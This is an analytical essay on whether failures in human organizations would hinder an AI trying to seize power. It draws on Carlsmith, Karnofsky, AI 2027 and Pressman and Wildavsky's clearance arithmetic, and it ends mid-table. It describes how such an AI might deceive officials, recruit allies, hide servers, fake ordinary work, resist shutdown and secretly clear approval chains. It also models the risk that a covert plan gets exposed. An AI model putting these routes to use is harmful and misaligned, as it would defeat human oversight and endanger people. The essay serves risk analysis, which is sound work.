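# How implementation gaps in human organizations constrain an AI seeking power

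## Why an AI seeking power would need people to act for it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot take back. AI safety researchers have described many ways this could happen, and in many of them the AI works through people by setting up companies, paying contractors, winning over officials or steering the leaders of a state. But companies and governments often fail to carry out their own leaders' orders. Anyone estimating the probability of a takeover therefore needs to know whether this unreliability would hinder an AI too, and by how much.

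### What it means for an AI to seek power

An AI could seek power without wanting to rule. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to show what gaining and keeping power over people would lead to. Such a system would have a reason to acquire money, computing power and protection against shutdown whatever its final goal, because these things help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this an instrumental incentive. Carlsmith notes that contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

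His full argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that merely look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in highly damaging ways (he suggests more than $1 trillion of damage as a threshold).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
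6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises coming true by 2070 at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. The unreliability of human organizations matters mostly for the fifth premise, in which an AI goes from doing great damage to being impossible to dislodge.

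Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would seek power at all. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual argument that they would: gaining power helps with most of the varied tasks a model is trained on, so the model learns to seek power and continues to do so in the real world. Amodei thinks this argument about incentives is too vague to count as proof. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike motivations from their training text and do not pursue one narrow goal. He still considers the danger real, because models behave unpredictably and some of their unwanted behaviour could be coherent, persistent and destructive.

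That disagreement is about whether an AI would try to gain power. Friction in human organizations mainly affects whether it would succeed, but the prospect of success also affects whether it would try. According to a summary of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over easily. Without that assumption, an AI faces a harder choice, because it has less reason to begin if it expects the people acting for it to bungle the plan or report it.

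### Acting without a body

The "powerful AI" that Amodei worries about has no physical form. Like a remote worker, it has text, audio, video, a keyboard and mouse, and internet access. It can use these to give people directions, order materials, direct experiments, and operate existing robots or laboratory equipment. Millions of copies could run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although Amodei says the response time of the physical world may slow them down.

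To have an effect, an AI has to own things, hire or persuade people, or control machines, and each of these depends on something outside the AI. Owning a building requires a registry that records the owner, a bank that handles the payment and somebody to look after the site. Hiring works only if contractors turn up and do the work as described. An official whom the AI has persuaded still has to persuade colleagues. Controlling machines requires the fewest people, but technicians still have to repair the robots and utility workers have to keep the electricity on, at least until machines can do those jobs too.

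Amodei answers the objection that an AI has no body by saying that it could take control of existing robotic systems such as self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build its own. He also doubts that physical presence is necessary, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. This is true, but an AI working at a distance would face the same difficulties as the head of a large company, who has not met most of the employees either. Instructions from head office regularly arrive on the shop floor changed or not at all.

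### The implementation gap

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities in the United States asked the public to wear masks, and many people did not. Adam Elkus (2023) points out in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* that the task was simple and the institutions behind it had enormous resources. Such a difference between what a decision orders and what people do is called an implementation gap.

Implementation gaps have several causes. Suppose the director of a supermarket chain decides that all customers must wear masks. The legal department, the union and perhaps the shops' landlords have to agree before the rule can take effect. Each of these agreements is a *clearance*, which is one agreement by one participant that a plan needs before it can go on. The order then passes from the director to regional managers and then to store managers, and each of them repeats it a little differently or with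 a little less force. *Control loss* is the share of a leader's intention that disappears as an order travels down a hierarchy.

A guard at a shop door has to decide whether to turn away a regular customer who has left his mask at home. *Discretion* is this freedom of front-line staff to decide how, or whether, to apply a rule. Some shops put up a mask sign and do nothing more. Others enforce the rule to the letter, but customers wear their masks under their chins. Both are cases of *decoupling*, which means formally adopting a policy without practising it, or practising it without achieving its purpose. *Organizational friction* is the wider term for the delay, refusal, distortion and cost that anyone faces when acting through other people and institutions.

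All of this can happen without anyone in the supermarket opposing the director. An AI would face the same problem even if its agents were perfectly loyal or didn't know they were working for an AI.

### The dispute over takeover stories

Elkus complains in the magazine *The New Atlantis* that in stories of AI takeover, "it is only human beings that encounter friction." He takes the word from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for what obstructs a plan, such as wrong information, broken equipment and, above all, other people. In one scenario Elkus discusses, from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, an AI with no body uses persuasion, bribery and blackmail to assemble a network of accomplices. In another, from LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, a language model plays governments off against one another. The AI in these stories depends entirely on others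 to act, yet it has no serious trouble getting them to do what it wants.

Elkus gives several reasons to expect that an AI would have trouble getting people to act for it. People have their own interests, are hard for others to predict, and sometimes act against their own good. Policymakers have a poor record of predicting and controlling how a whole population will respond to a policy, which is a different ability from designing the best one. Elkus's main historical example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but he also describes people outwitting software. Uber and Lyft drivers coordinated price surges against the algorithms that managed them. Fake users and fake clicks have corrupted much of the data that the digital economy runs on, so an AI that studied people through such data would learn many false things about them. The AI's opponents would also have AI tools.

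Elkus offers these as illustrations and does not try to count how often plans fail. He grants that his objections do not "decisively refute" the scenarios. The mask example is also an imperfect guide to takeover, because mask guidance works only if most of a very large population complies, while a covert plan might need only a few dozen people and could seek out those inclined to agree. Online fraud makes money this way even though almost everyone ignores the message. Elkus's own article repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that hackers and scammers have stolen huge sums and broken into important systems purely through the internet. So how much protection friction offers depends heavily on how many particular people a plan cannot do without.

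A year earlier, James Fodor's *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios* (2022) had made a related objection to three articles, by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that warn of a hostile takeover by highly capable AI. Part of his critique concerns the speed of scientific research and the years it takes to develop and manufacture new technology. The rest concerns how an AI would get people to act for it. Robots with the dexterity of human hands seemed a long way off, so many writers described AIs recruiting humans, and Fodor asked how they would do so. In his view, leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan shaped the world largely because they could persuade large numbers of people to follow them, through personal presence, oratory and their own accomplishments. He finds it much less clear that an AI could inspire that loyalty by text or video. A human front man might, but then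 the AI would depend on him to keep the followers loyal. The AI could also use bribes and threats, but Fodor doubts that successful leaders have relied mainly on those.

Fodor also asks how an AI would get the skill to manage large groups. He says many discussions simply define the AI as having it. People learn social skills over years of dealing with others, and many clever and wealthy people never learn much of them. Fodor could not see how developers would train a machine to do this. He does not say that any of these problems is impossible to overcome, but he wants writers to explain the ability before they describe a takeover that depends on it.

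*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the objection to commerce. A company with the first human-level AI would still have to refine physical designs, find components, run trials with customers, obtain regulatory approval and sell the product. Automation could shorten some of these steps, but others involve a lot of dealing with people, and competitors would lobby against the company throughout. The author expects the company's monopoly on such AI to be fairly short. If so, the company could lose its advantage through delay alone.

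One reader replied to Fodor's post that history has many examples of people who ruled from behind the throne with no official title. Sometimes the official rulers rebelled and ended that hidden power, and sometimes they did not. The reader added that a charismatic AI might not even need to hide, since people could form personal relationships with it and come to trust it. Future AIs could learn to manipulate people because they would have read the whole internet and chatted with millions of people. A system that generalizes well to new tasks might generalize to manipulation too, and one that generalizes badly would hardly count as artificial general intelligence, the broadly capable AI that the debate is about.

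By 2026, Amodei could list deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours already seen in AI systems, even though AI companies train their models to follow instructions. But deceiving or threatening a person is easier than getting an organization of thousands to carry out a plan. Even someone who controls a king from behind the throne has to govern through the king's officials, who may delay or evade orders.

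The same reader conceded that there is no science of takeover. There is military science, knowledge of how to win elections, and a few books on seizing power in a dictatorship, but the reader found no general study of how agents surrounded by other agents build influence and reach large goals over long periods. Evidence therefore has to come from related subjects, such as research on how governments carry out policy and the history of coups and conspiracies, each of which applies only partly to an AI.

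The opposing view is that a capable enough AI would need few people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the future "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." People might instead hand over control willingly, perhaps because an AI had persuaded them to. Kokotajlo considers this much more probable than most people seem to think.

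### What would count as an answer

To judge how much implementation gaps would constrain an AI seeking power, we need a specific threat model, meaning a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, rather than general claims about human stubbornness or the power of intelligence. We can then identify the steps that need somebody to agree, obey or look away, and estimate how often people fail at steps of that kind, keeping in mind that human plotters and executives have some advantages over an AI and lack others. The answer also depends on whether the AI can *bypass* a step, meaning reach its goal without the human organization that would normally have to act, because the failure rate of a bypassed step no longer protects anyone.

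The following chapters cover these topics in that order. They then cover delays in stopping an AI, because the companies and governments that would have to do it are also human organizations with implementation gaps. After that, they include friction in a risk estimate.

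## Listing the steps of a takeover scenario that need human cooperation

Researchers usually write takeover scenarios as stories, and a story can cover a difficult step in half a sentence. To find these steps, a reader can mark each point where the AI gains something, such as money, computers or official permission. A gain belongs on the list if somebody has to act, agree or fail to notice for it to happen. If two organizations have to act, such as a bank and a city council, the gain counts as two steps because they fail in different ways.

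Four questions then show how far a step depends on people:

1. **Which organization must act?** The answer tells the reader whose record of failures to look up.
2. **Would its people know whom they serve?** People who think they have an ordinary client will apply their ordinary rules. People who know that the client is an AI with plans of its own can refuse, report it or raise their price.
3. **Must the step stay secret?** A secret plan cannot advertise for staff or sue a contractor who disappears with the money. It also risks *exposure*, which means discovery by someone able to act against it. An open plan avoids these problems but gives opponents time to object.
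4. **What could replace the people?** If software, robots or a different organization could do the work, the AI may be able to bypass the step.

Staff may know that an AI is giving them instructions and still believe it works for their employer. The question of whom they serve therefore has to cover the AI's aims as well as its identity.

### Mechanisms without a plot

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could decide whether an AI's bid for power succeeds: improving its own capabilities, secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labor, social influence, new technology, coordination between copies, and destructive capacity. He includes the list partly to show that going from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. A footnote adds that a strategically sophisticated AI is less likely to make bids that would probably fail.

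Carlsmith does not put these factors in order or suggest that a takeover needs all of them. Some are not steps, such as secrecy, which is a condition that the steps have to meet, and coordination, which is an advantage that copies of an AI might have over groups of people.

The number of people a mechanism requires depends on how the AI uses it. Carlsmith mentions hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways to get computing power. Renting requires a data centre company to accept a customer. Manufacturing requires a chip factory, which costs billions of dollars and would attract attention. Money could come from theft, investment, sales or influence over the wealthy, and each involves different people.

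Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways an AI could get human labor. How much labor it would need depends on the role people still have in the economy and on how much automated machinery the AI controls. He expects automated factories, vehicles and power grids to be much easier for an AI to control than those that need workers, and he thinks there may be many more of them by the time such an AI exists. A step that takes thousands of workers today might take very few in ten years, so a list of steps should give each one an approximate date.

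Carlsmith also points out that an AI that outperforms the best individual may not outperform the best organization, particularly one with well-behaved AI systems of its own. The AI would face companies, banks and governments watching for trouble. He finds it plausible that people would contain some serious AI failures, including thefts and seizures of infrastructure, and would respond with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans.

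But he also allows that an AI could gain power largely by selling useful goods and services, and might at some point operate openly with human support. People would then cooperate because it benefited them, and the AI would have much less to hide.

### Human allies and a safe place for servers

Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if AIs no more capable than people worked together to overthrow humanity. His answer, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, is that they could win by numbers. He assumes that training such an AI takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

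10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Divided among many copies, that is roughly 300 million AIs working for a year each. The total is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

These AIs would still run on computers, and if the plan became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment.

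His appendix describes several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or a promise of good treatment after the takeover, and these allies could rent servers and acquire property. The authorities might find the danger hard to detect because people would officially own the headquarters. Alternatively, the AIs could threaten political leaders and chief executives, or use a company's own servers while faking the signs of ordinary work. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

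These routes need very different amounts of cooperation. Faking work requires no allies, only staff who fail to notice. Property held by allies requires a small group who keep their word, plus a landlord, a bank and an electricity company that need not know anything unusual is going on. An ally recruited with a promise about life after the takeover knows about the plan and could go to the police. A deal with a government requires political leaders to agree and their ministries and armed forces to follow. Karnofsky mentions such a deal in only part of one sentence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario discussed below, US intelligence agencies worry about a similar deal, in which an escaped AI allies with a foreign adversary for protection.

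The appendix has two versions of the story. In one, companies have already put AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, so most of the cooperation has happened before any plot begins, without the AI asking for it. In the other, people allow human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers. A single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits a few allies and earns money, until those allies are running a huge number of AIs. To outsiders, this might look like people renting servers for financial trading. The allies matter more in this version because the AI starts with so little. But Karnofsky notes that customers generally do not have to appear in person to rent server time, so an AI might be able to rent it without allies.

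### A takeover with official permission

Karnofsky's AIs need a hiding place, whereas the AI in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gets most of what it needs by asking for it. The takeover happens in one of the scenario's two endings, the one in which the United States and China continue to race each other.

In October 2027, researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, suspect that their AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. If two of the six had voted the other way, the company would have had to stop using it. The scenario's other ending, in which people stay in control, branches off at this point.

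Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 supplies the committee with evidence that encourages trust and becomes an adviser to members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same claim about the US in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones for new factories, waive the usual rules and let AI plan the work. Investors put in trillions of dollars. High pay attracts workers who have lost their jobs, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

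In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor, which secretly carries out a bargain between the AIs. The successor gets permission in 2030 to expand into areas where people live, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone.

Agent-5, the AI in the scenario "AI 2027", needs very little secret organization, because officials and workers know they are dealing with an AI and are mistaken only about its aims. "AI 2027" also doesn't assume superhuman persuasion. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup by late 2027, but it prefers to work through existing politics because people could probably still switch it off.

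AI 2027 includes organizational friction, but unevenly. In 2026, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of OpenBrain's systems. In 2028, new medicines still pass through the US drug regulator painfully slowly, though faster than ever before. Yet in that same year the government opens the special zones and fills them with working factories. AI 2027 compares this to the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make aircraft. The wartime conversion is good evidence that industry can change quickly once a government has committed itself, but weaker evidence of how quickly two governments would commit themselves on the advice of an AI.

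In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo says that AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would not produce centuries of social change in a year, because people would still think at their usual pace. Because AI assistants would help them, he expects more change than in a normal year, but less than centuries' worth.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But by November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in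 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

These revisions concern how fast AI improves, not how fast a ministry or building contractor works. If AI arrives sooner and institutions move at the same speed, the steps that need people will take up a larger share of the time between the first capable system and a takeover. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), describes a US–Chinese agreement to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The team presents it as a recommendation, so it does not replace the takeover story.

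### The steps side by side

The table applies the four questions to the main steps that involve people. The answers for Carlsmith are the least certain because he describes mechanisms without saying who uses them or when.

| Source | Step | Which organization must act? | Would its people know whom they serve? | Must it stay secret? | What could replace the people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Get computing power | Data centre companies or chip makers | Not if the AI passes for a business | The customer's identity, probably | Hacking |
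| Carlsmith | Use human labor | Contractors, employees or criminals | Some would, depending on how the AI recruits them | Usually | Robots and automated factories |
| Carlsmith | Gain social influence | Parties, regulators, courts, media | Mostly not | Often, though open lobbying is possible | Nothing, since the aim is to change what people do |
| Karnofsky | Spread AIs through the economy | Companies that buy AI | They know it is an AI, but not its aims | Only the aims | Hacked or rented servers |
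| Karnofsky | Hold property and servers | A few allies, with landlords and banks | Some allies would; landlords and banks would not | Yes, until the AIs can defend the site | Faked work on a company's servers |
| Karnofsky | Make a deal with a government | Political leaders and armed forces | Leaders would know at least part of it | Perhaps at first | Property held by allies |
| *AI 2027* | Survive the committee's vote | Company and government representatives | They have been warned, but are unsure | Only the aims | Nothing at that date |
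| *AI 2027* | Win officials' trust | White House, Congress, military | They know it is an AI, but not its aims | Only the aims | An open coup, at greater risk |
| *AI 2027* | Build factories in special zones | Two governments, investors, builders | They know it is an AI, but not its aims | Only the aims | Robots, once there are enough |
| *AI 2027* | Replace both AIs with one | Two governments and international monitors | They believe the new AI serves both countries | Yes, the AIs' private bargain | A war between the AIs |
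| *AI 2027* | Expand beyond the zones | Governments around the world | They know it is an AI, but not its aims | Only the aims | Force |

Of the AIs in the three sources, the one in *AI 2027* is by far the most capable, and it depends on the largest organizations, including two national governments and their armed forces. Karnofsky's human-level AIs might manage with a few allies and some ordinary commercial services, even though weaker AIs have fewer alternatives to relying on organizations.

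Some scenarios fit the expected pattern. Karnofsky's lone AI needs allies more than his large population of AIs does, and the AIs in *AI 2027* need people less as the number of robots grows. Karnofsky also summarizes an older argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a vastly superhuman AI develops weapons that are quick and cheap to build and can overpower human armies. Such an AI would need help from almost no organizations.

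This is partly because a scenario shows one chosen route to power, and the AI may have had others. Agent-5 works through governments because that is safer for it than a coup. A weaker AI may need people's help but be unable to win over a government, so it uses a few contractors instead. The amount of cooperation in a scenario also depends on the size of what the AI is trying to build. Three scenarios are too few to separate these influences, and an AI's capability alone doesn't reliably predict how much friction it would meet.

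### Steps that build and steps that disrupt

Steps that build something lasting need much more cooperation than steps that only disrupt, and they need it for years. A new factory, for example, stops producing if its workers leave or its suppliers stop delivering electricity or spare parts, while one person may be able to sabotage it with a single action.

Carlsmith's category of social influence includes some steps that need human cooperation and some that don't. An AI that wanted a favourable law would have to keep a majority of legislators on its side until the vote and then rely on officials to apply the law. An AI that wanted to weaken a government's response could spread confusion and mistrust without anyone's agreement. Slow and quarrelling offices obstruct an AI that is trying to get something done through them, but they help one that only wants to stop them from reacting.

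But disruption alone does not give an AI lasting control. In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that studies AI capabilities, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its own power stations and buildings, and eventually mine raw materials and manufacture chips. She argues that AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also cause their own end. *AI 2027* fits this argument, since its AI kills people only after robots can run the economy.

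Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people were still alive and doing important physical work. The AIs might also manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would make the AIs self-sufficient. In both cases the AIs would need many people to keep turning up for work, whether out of fear, for pay or because they did not know what had happened.

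That number is disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggests that an AI civilization might run on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee first says tens of millions of people, then adds that he does not know the exact figure. He expects a larger number because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile and a robot can do 99 percent of the work there, somebody still has to be at the mine for the last 1 percent.

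Both discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them, much like the builders in *AI 2027*. An AI could then replace specialists with people without special training. Each worker would be easier to replace, but the AI would still need workers, and Lee hopes people would not put up with this arrangement.

### Common mistakes

The length of a step's description is a poor guide to its difficulty. *AI 2027* covers the waiver of rules in the special zones in a few words, but each government would need legal authority for it and would have to deal with landowners, local officials and courts. Karnofsky's "recruit a few human allies" is just as brief, although a single unreliable ally could expose the plan. Renting a server also takes few words to describe, but it is easy enough that businesses do it every day.

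Critics can make the opposite mistake of demanding a step that the scenario does not need. An AI does not need to be able to convince any person of any claim it chooses, and *AI 2027* expresses doubt that even a superintelligence could do this with a typical person. Karnofsky's AIs do not need a deal with a government if their allies already hold enough property. Critics can test a step by removing it and asking whether the AI could still reach the end of the story. Karnofsky's AIs pass this test without the deal because they have other ways to get a headquarters, but the AI in *AI 2027* needs its robots to kill everyone and survive.

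The same test helps separate alternatives from requirements. Karnofsky joins many of his routes with "or", so the AIs need only one of them to work. A reader who treats them all as links in one chain will greatly underestimate the chance of a takeover. *AI 2027* says that its team explored many other branches and is not particularly attached to the published one. If one step in that branch proves unrealistic, the branch becomes less likely, but the AI might have had another way forward.

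Friction can matter in a takeover scenario even if the last step needs no human cooperation. The killing in *AI 2027* needs none, but it comes after more than two years in which officials, investors and builders gave the AI what it asked for. Looking only at the killing misses the steps at which refusal or delay could still have changed the outcome.

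## Estimating whether a chain of approvals would succeed

A takeover plan that works through institutions may need dozens of people to agree. Even if each of them is likely to agree, the chance that they all do can be very small. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) calculates this chance for a jobs programme in Oakland, California, that produced few jobs although almost everyone involved supported it. The same calculation is a good starting point for anyone who has a list of the approvals a plan needs, but it suits some plans much better than others, and it needs an extra term if the plan is secret.

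### The Oakland hangar

In 1965 the US Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency that paid for public works in areas with high unemployment. The EDA soon chose Oakland for a concentrated effort. Unemployment among the city's men had been 8 percent in 1960, and it was worst among young black men, many of whom had left school early and had few skills. In 1966 the EDA had $23 million available for Oakland and announced that its projects would create 3,000 jobs.

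A large part of the money was for an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Oakland Museum of California has a newspaper picture from April 1966 of the planned "$10.6 million superhangar", big enough for the largest jet then under construction. The EDA would give the money to the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, which would build the hangar and lease it to World Airways. In return, World would hire unemployed people from Oakland, first to build the hangar and then to maintain aircraft in it. The EDA and World would arrange their training together.

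The EDA wanted a contract that would let it reclaim money if World did not hire enough of these people. World refused and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The EDA used this request to press World on hiring, then turned the Port down in early 1969. That year World replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minority workers.

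The training programme needed approval from World, the EDA, a California state department and units of two federal departments. After nearly two years of reviews and negotiations, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it. Nobody signed contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971, about five years after the announcement of 3,000 jobs. By then the EDA had spent roughly $10 million in Oakland. Its projects had created 100 jobs at most, and only a few went to the long-term unemployed.

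The case is useful because nobody set out to stop the programme. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that Congress had provided the money, local leaders seemed to be in favour, and there was little apparent conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes of failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character". That description fits the training programme better than it fits the contract. World's objection to repaying money was a real conflict of interest, since each side wanted the other to bear the risk. Such disputes over terms can last for years even when people agree on the goal.

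Oakland's mayor, John Reading, rejected the verdict of failure. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, describes a letter that Reading sent to the *New York Times* after it reviewed the book favourably. Reading wrote that, according to the Port, a terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 new jobs, about 40 percent of them for minority workers. The Port had received the federal money, so it had a reason to report good results. Miernyk could not check the claim, because the official employment figures covered five counties and could not isolate the effect of a few projects in one city. The spending is uncertain too. Miernyk gives a total of more than $26 million on 53 Oakland projects by the end of 1972, well above the $10 million usually quoted for the years to 1971.

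Even Pressman and Wildavsky made an exception for one small project, a health centre in West Oakland. If the Port's figure is roughly right, projects with the same sponsor in the same city turned out very differently, and the hangar was among the worst.

### Multiplying the clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in the Oakland programme, where it could continue only with an agreement. At many of them, several participants had to consent separately, so the programme needed 70 clearances in all.

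Let *p* be the probability that a participant gives one clearance. The calculation then relies on three assumptions: *p* is the same for every clearance, one participant's answer has no influence on another's, and the programme needs every clearance. Under these assumptions the chance of getting two clearances is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all 70 is

success = *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of each clearance (*p*) | Chance of all 70 | Number of clearances that brings success below one half |
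|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |

A programme that depends on the agreement of 70 participants would succeed about once in 1,600 attempts, even if each participant agreed nine times out of ten. For a 90 percent chance of success, each participant would have to agree 99.85 percent of the time.

This formula is why the book's subtitle includes the words "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All". But many federal programmes do work. According to Miernyk, the EDA itself had committed $1.44 billion to about 3,000 public works projects by June 1973, which would be hard to explain if each project had one chance in 1,600. Either officials agree far more often than 90 percent of the time, or the formula leaves out something they do when a participant refuses.

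### Persistence, packages and bandwagons

Elinor Bowen took up this puzzle in 1982. According to *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989), she relaxed the assumption that clearances are independent. She also pointed to ordinary tactics that raise the chance of success, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can help.

Persistence is the most powerful of them. Suppose that *p* is 0.90 and that an official can ask each participant up to three times, with each request having an independent 90 percent chance of success. All three requests fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the chance of getting each clearance rises to 0.999, and the chance of getting all 70 is 0.999⁷⁰, or 0.93. Allowing just two requests per participant raises the chance of getting all 70 from 0.0006 to 0.49.

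Packaging means asking for several clearances at once. If an official can combine the 70 clearances into ten packages, each with a 90 percent chance of approval, the programme succeeds with probability 0.90¹⁰, or 0.35. This works only if people accept a package more readily than they would accept all its parts separately. Seven separate clearances at 0.90 each have a joint chance of 0.48, and if each package had only that chance, the programme's chance would be 0.0006 again. A package can do better when it includes something each participant wants, so that they accept the parts they dislike.

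A bandwagon forms when early agreements make later ones more likely. If the first ten participants each agree with probability 0.90, and the other 60, seeing this support, each agree with probability 0.995, the chance of success is 0.26. In the extreme case, one event, such as the president's public backing, decides all 70 answers, and the programme succeeds with probability 0.90. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, because a refusal from a respected department may give others a reason to refuse.

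Officials can also reduce the policy by giving up a goal and the clearances it needs. At *p* = 0.95, cutting the number of clearances from 70 to 40 raises the chance of success from 0.028 to 0.13, but the programme then achieves less. World's second hiring plan was such a reduction, and it removed part of the reason for building the hangar.

Oakland also gives reason to doubt that persistence will work. The figure of 0.93 is right only if each new request has the same chance as the first, but people usually refuse for a reason, and that reason may still be there a month later. World disliked the repayment clause however often the EDA raised it. The EDA had set up a task force of young staff to speed up the Oakland projects, but Miernyk found no evidence that it did, and the agency's staff in Washington apparently felt less urgency.

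Repeating refused requests also takes time. At *p* = 0.90, getting 70 clearances will take about 78 requests. If each request takes three weeks and they must be made one after another, the process lasts four and a half years. A programme can therefore get every clearance and still deliver its jobs too late for the people who needed them.

### Where the probabilities come from

In 1989, Ernest Alexander, a scholar of urban planning, raised objections to the formula beyond its missing tactics. He tested how sensitive the result was to the inputs and concluded that the supposed proof depends on the model's assumptions and computations. He also found no empirical basis for the probabilities Pressman and Wildavsky had used.

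This objection is damaging because, as the table above shows, moving *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of success from almost zero to about even, and few people could say which value describes a city council or a bank. Nobody had based *p* on a count of how often officials refuse requests. O'Toole, who admires the book, says that it tells a gripping story with a theory fitted to it afterwards.

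A single failed programme cannot provide the missing number either, especially one in Oakland, which Miernyk calls a very difficult target with a low probability of success. Over the years the EDA drifted into a policy of helping the most depressed places first, where projects were most likely to fail. The total of 3,000 public works projects has the opposite bias, because it leaves out applications that never received a commitment of money.

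One could estimate *p* by working backwards from a better record. If half of all programmes with 70 clearances succeeded, the formula would give a *p* of about 0.99. But this would be the chance of getting a clearance eventually, after all the officials' reminders, compromises and second attempts. Adding three tries per clearance to this figure would count persistence twice. The figure would also be wrong for a secret plan, because it would include second attempts that a secret planner might not dare to make.

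Alexander's remaining objection is that the formula fits only one of the ways organizations carry out policy. It does not fit the committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*, for example. If each of the ten members had a 60 percent chance of voting in favour, independently of the rest, the chance of at least six votes in favour would be 0.63. Treating the ten votes as ten necessary clearances would give 0.006, about a hundred times too low.

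A customer who wants a bank account is in a similar position, because one bank out of many is enough. Alexander adds that successful implementation may require organizations to depend on one another, which conflicts with the idea that each additional participant is only one more chance to fail. For example, a supplier that expects years of business from a customer has a reason to sort out problems that a stranger would walk away from.

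The formula is still right for plans in which several particular people must all say yes and nobody can replace them.

### When a refusal can expose the plan

Bowen's tactics suit a government agency, which can ask again, bargain in meetings and announce who has already agreed. They are harder to use in a covert plan, because anyone who refuses has learned something about the plan and may mention it to a colleague or report it to the police. The formula below adds this risk to Pressman and Wildavsky's model. The formula and its figures are new and illustrative, and don't come from a published study.

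Suppose that each refusal exposes the plan with probability *d*, and that exposure ends it. If a refusal does not expose the plan, the AI may ask again as often as it likes, either going back to the same participant or approaching another who could give the same clearance. Let *q* be the chance that it gets the clearance in the end. There are two ways for this to happen:

- The first request succeeds, with probability *p*.
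- The first request fails without exposing the plan, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The AI is then back where it started and again has the chance *q*.

Adding these together gives

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*q*,

and solving for *q* gives

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

For 70 clearances, the chance of success is *q*⁷⁰. If *d* is 0, refusals do no harm and the AI eventually gets every clearance. If *d* is 1, the first refusal ends the plan, so *q* equals *p* and we get the original formula.

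| Chance of each clearance (*p*) | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
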